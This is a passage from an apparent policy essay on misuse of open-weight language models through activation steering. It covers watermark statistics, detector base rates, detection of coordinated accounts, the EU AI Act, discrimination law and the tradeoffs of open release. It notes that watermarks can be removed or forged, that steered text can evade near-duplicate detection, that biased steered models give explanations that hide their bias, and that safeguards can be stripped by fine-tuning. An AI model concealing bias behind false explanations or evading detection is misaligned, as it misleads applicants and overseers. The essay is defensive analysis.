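In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 would come from the favored halves by chance. If 130 do, the score is 4.2, which is the excess of 30 divided by the standard deviation of 7.07. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Watermarking suits companies that run their own models. Users of an open-weight model control the software and don't have to apply the watermark. Developers can instead try to build a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that later changes to the model can remove it. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge watermarks, which could make a genuine post look AI-generated.

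A platform could look for statistical signs of AI writing in unmarked text, but many honest people also write with AI. Suppose that, of 100,000 posts, an influence operation generated 1,000 with AI, honest users wrote 10,000 with AI, and people wrote the other 89,000 without it. A detector that catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 percent of human text would flag 900 posts from the operation, 9,000 posts that honest users wrote with AI, and 1,780 posts written without AI. Fewer than 8 percent of the flagged posts would come from the operation.

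Detection works better on a collection of texts that investigators already suspect. Small differences that mean little in one post can add up over thousands of posts, as in the rewriting test on CopyCop's French articles.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms can look for accounts that act together, whoever or whatever wrote their posts. One approach compares the links that accounts share. Suppose 1,000 articles about an election circulate in a week, and two unconnected accounts each share 10 of them at random. The expected number in common is

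10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1

If two accounts posted the same six links, each within minutes of the other, coincidence is unlikely. But genuine supporters of the same party can also post the same links, because they read the same outlets and follow the same campaigners. Investigators therefore need to compare suspicious accounts with groups of such supporters. Shared internet addresses and accounts created in batches can provide further evidence of coordination.

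This defense fits the misuse well because steering changes only the text. Steering with a direction for Turkey doesn't change when an account posts, what it links to or which server it uses. Steering could weaken methods that search for nearly identical posts, since steered text can be more varied than prompted text. The Zurich experiment on Reddit, in which users didn't notice the bots, suggests that user reports are a poor substitute for such methods.

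The European Union's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a legal reason to do this work. It requires them to assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake or automated accounts, and to take reasonable measures against them. But the method can miss operations that rely on other people's accounts, such as the accounts of influencers who shared CopyCop's stories.

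### The EU AI Act in December 2026

Several rules in the European Union's AI Act could apply to this misuse, though some have not yet taken effect. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among the practices banned since February 2025. The ban on manipulation covers deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Both effects would be hard to prove for one slanted article because most messages change opinions little.

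The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The act's recitals give ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people in such a situation. A campaign that used a minority's fears to cause its members serious harm might break the law, but a message that merely mentioned local customs would not.

The EU AI Act's disclosure rules have applied since August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. CopyCop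 seems to have published many articles without reading them, so the exception would not cover those. The European Commission has issued guidelines, and there is a voluntary code on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Covert operations will ignore disclosure rules, which mostly affect people who intend to obey them. In the experiment on labels, telling readers that AI had written a message also did not make it significantly less persuasive. The rules may still help honest publishers distinguish themselves from fake ones.

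The EU AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it sorts job applications, scores borrowers or is intended to influence how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work and make sure they keep logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them, until 2 December 2027 for most such systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

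The delay matters for steering because an auditor needs records of past decisions to replay them on a clean copy of the model. Once the duties apply, a lender could not shift them to the model's original developer because, as Mills notes, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

Developers of open models have lighter duties under the act. They are exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training effort is

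calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23, floating-point operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The strictest rules for general-purpose models would therefore not cover the kind of model that CopyCop probably used, or most of the models in published steering experiments.

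### Discrimination law for employers and lenders

Laws against discrimination apply whatever tool an employer or lender uses, so a lender who steered a model against Black applicants would be discriminating just as if it had told staff to reject them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on similar grounds. In the European Union, a directive from 2000 prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment and in access to goods and services.

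American law distinguishes between intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Deliberate steering is intentional discrimination, so the order does not excuse it. But investigators who find only a gap in approval rates may have trouble proving intent, so weaker enforcement of disparate-impact rules would help a lender who had hidden the steering well.

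The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. If a steered model rejected someone and the lender cited the applicant's debts, the stated reason would be false, but the applicant could not easily tell. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the models' explanations likewise did not reveal their bias.

European companies now have more freedom to look for such gaps. Testing a system for racial bias may require data on people's ethnic origin, which privacy law protects strictly. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process this data to find and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 extends the permission to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and meets the same safeguards. A bank could therefore check a model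 it had downloaded instead of relying on the developer's tests.

### What open release makes possible

Many defenses against discrimination depend on open weights. Auditors can compare a lender's decisions with those of a clean copy of the model only if they can obtain one, and Karvonen and Marks needed access to the model's activations to remove directions for race and gender. Studies of how models represent countries and parties used open models for the same reason. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a developer's claims and test a published model with the same tools an attacker would use.

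Local adaptation is another benefit. Commercial developers may have little incentive to improve a model's Bengali or its knowledge of a small region, but a university or a local company can fine-tune an open model to do this. This use resembles the misuse, because the university and the propagandist both want text that sounds local. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records there.

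A developer could offer some of these benefits without publishing the weights by letting selected researchers study the activations of a hosted model under supervision. This would allow many audits and much of the research on bias. Supervised access would be less useful to a hospital that cannot send records outside the building, or to a small language community that wants a model it can keep using if the provider stops supporting it.

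Developers often release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. Without the data, an auditor can measure a model's bias but can't trace it to its source or check whether the developer filtered the training text as claimed.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models would not fix the underlying weakness, because people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services. This is a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but it is less convincing as a reason to think restrictions would achieve nothing. The provider of a closed model can examine the training examples, watch how customers use the fine-tuned model and close their accounts, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian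 operators.

Withholding weights seems to offer little protection against the misuse of directions in particular. A ban on new open releases would prevent people from steering future models, but existing models would remain available, and experiments that directly compared steering with prompting mostly found prompting at least as effective. The ban would deny a propagandist some privacy and some improvement in quality, but it would also prevent a Bangladeshi developer who wanted a better Bengali model from building on the newest one.
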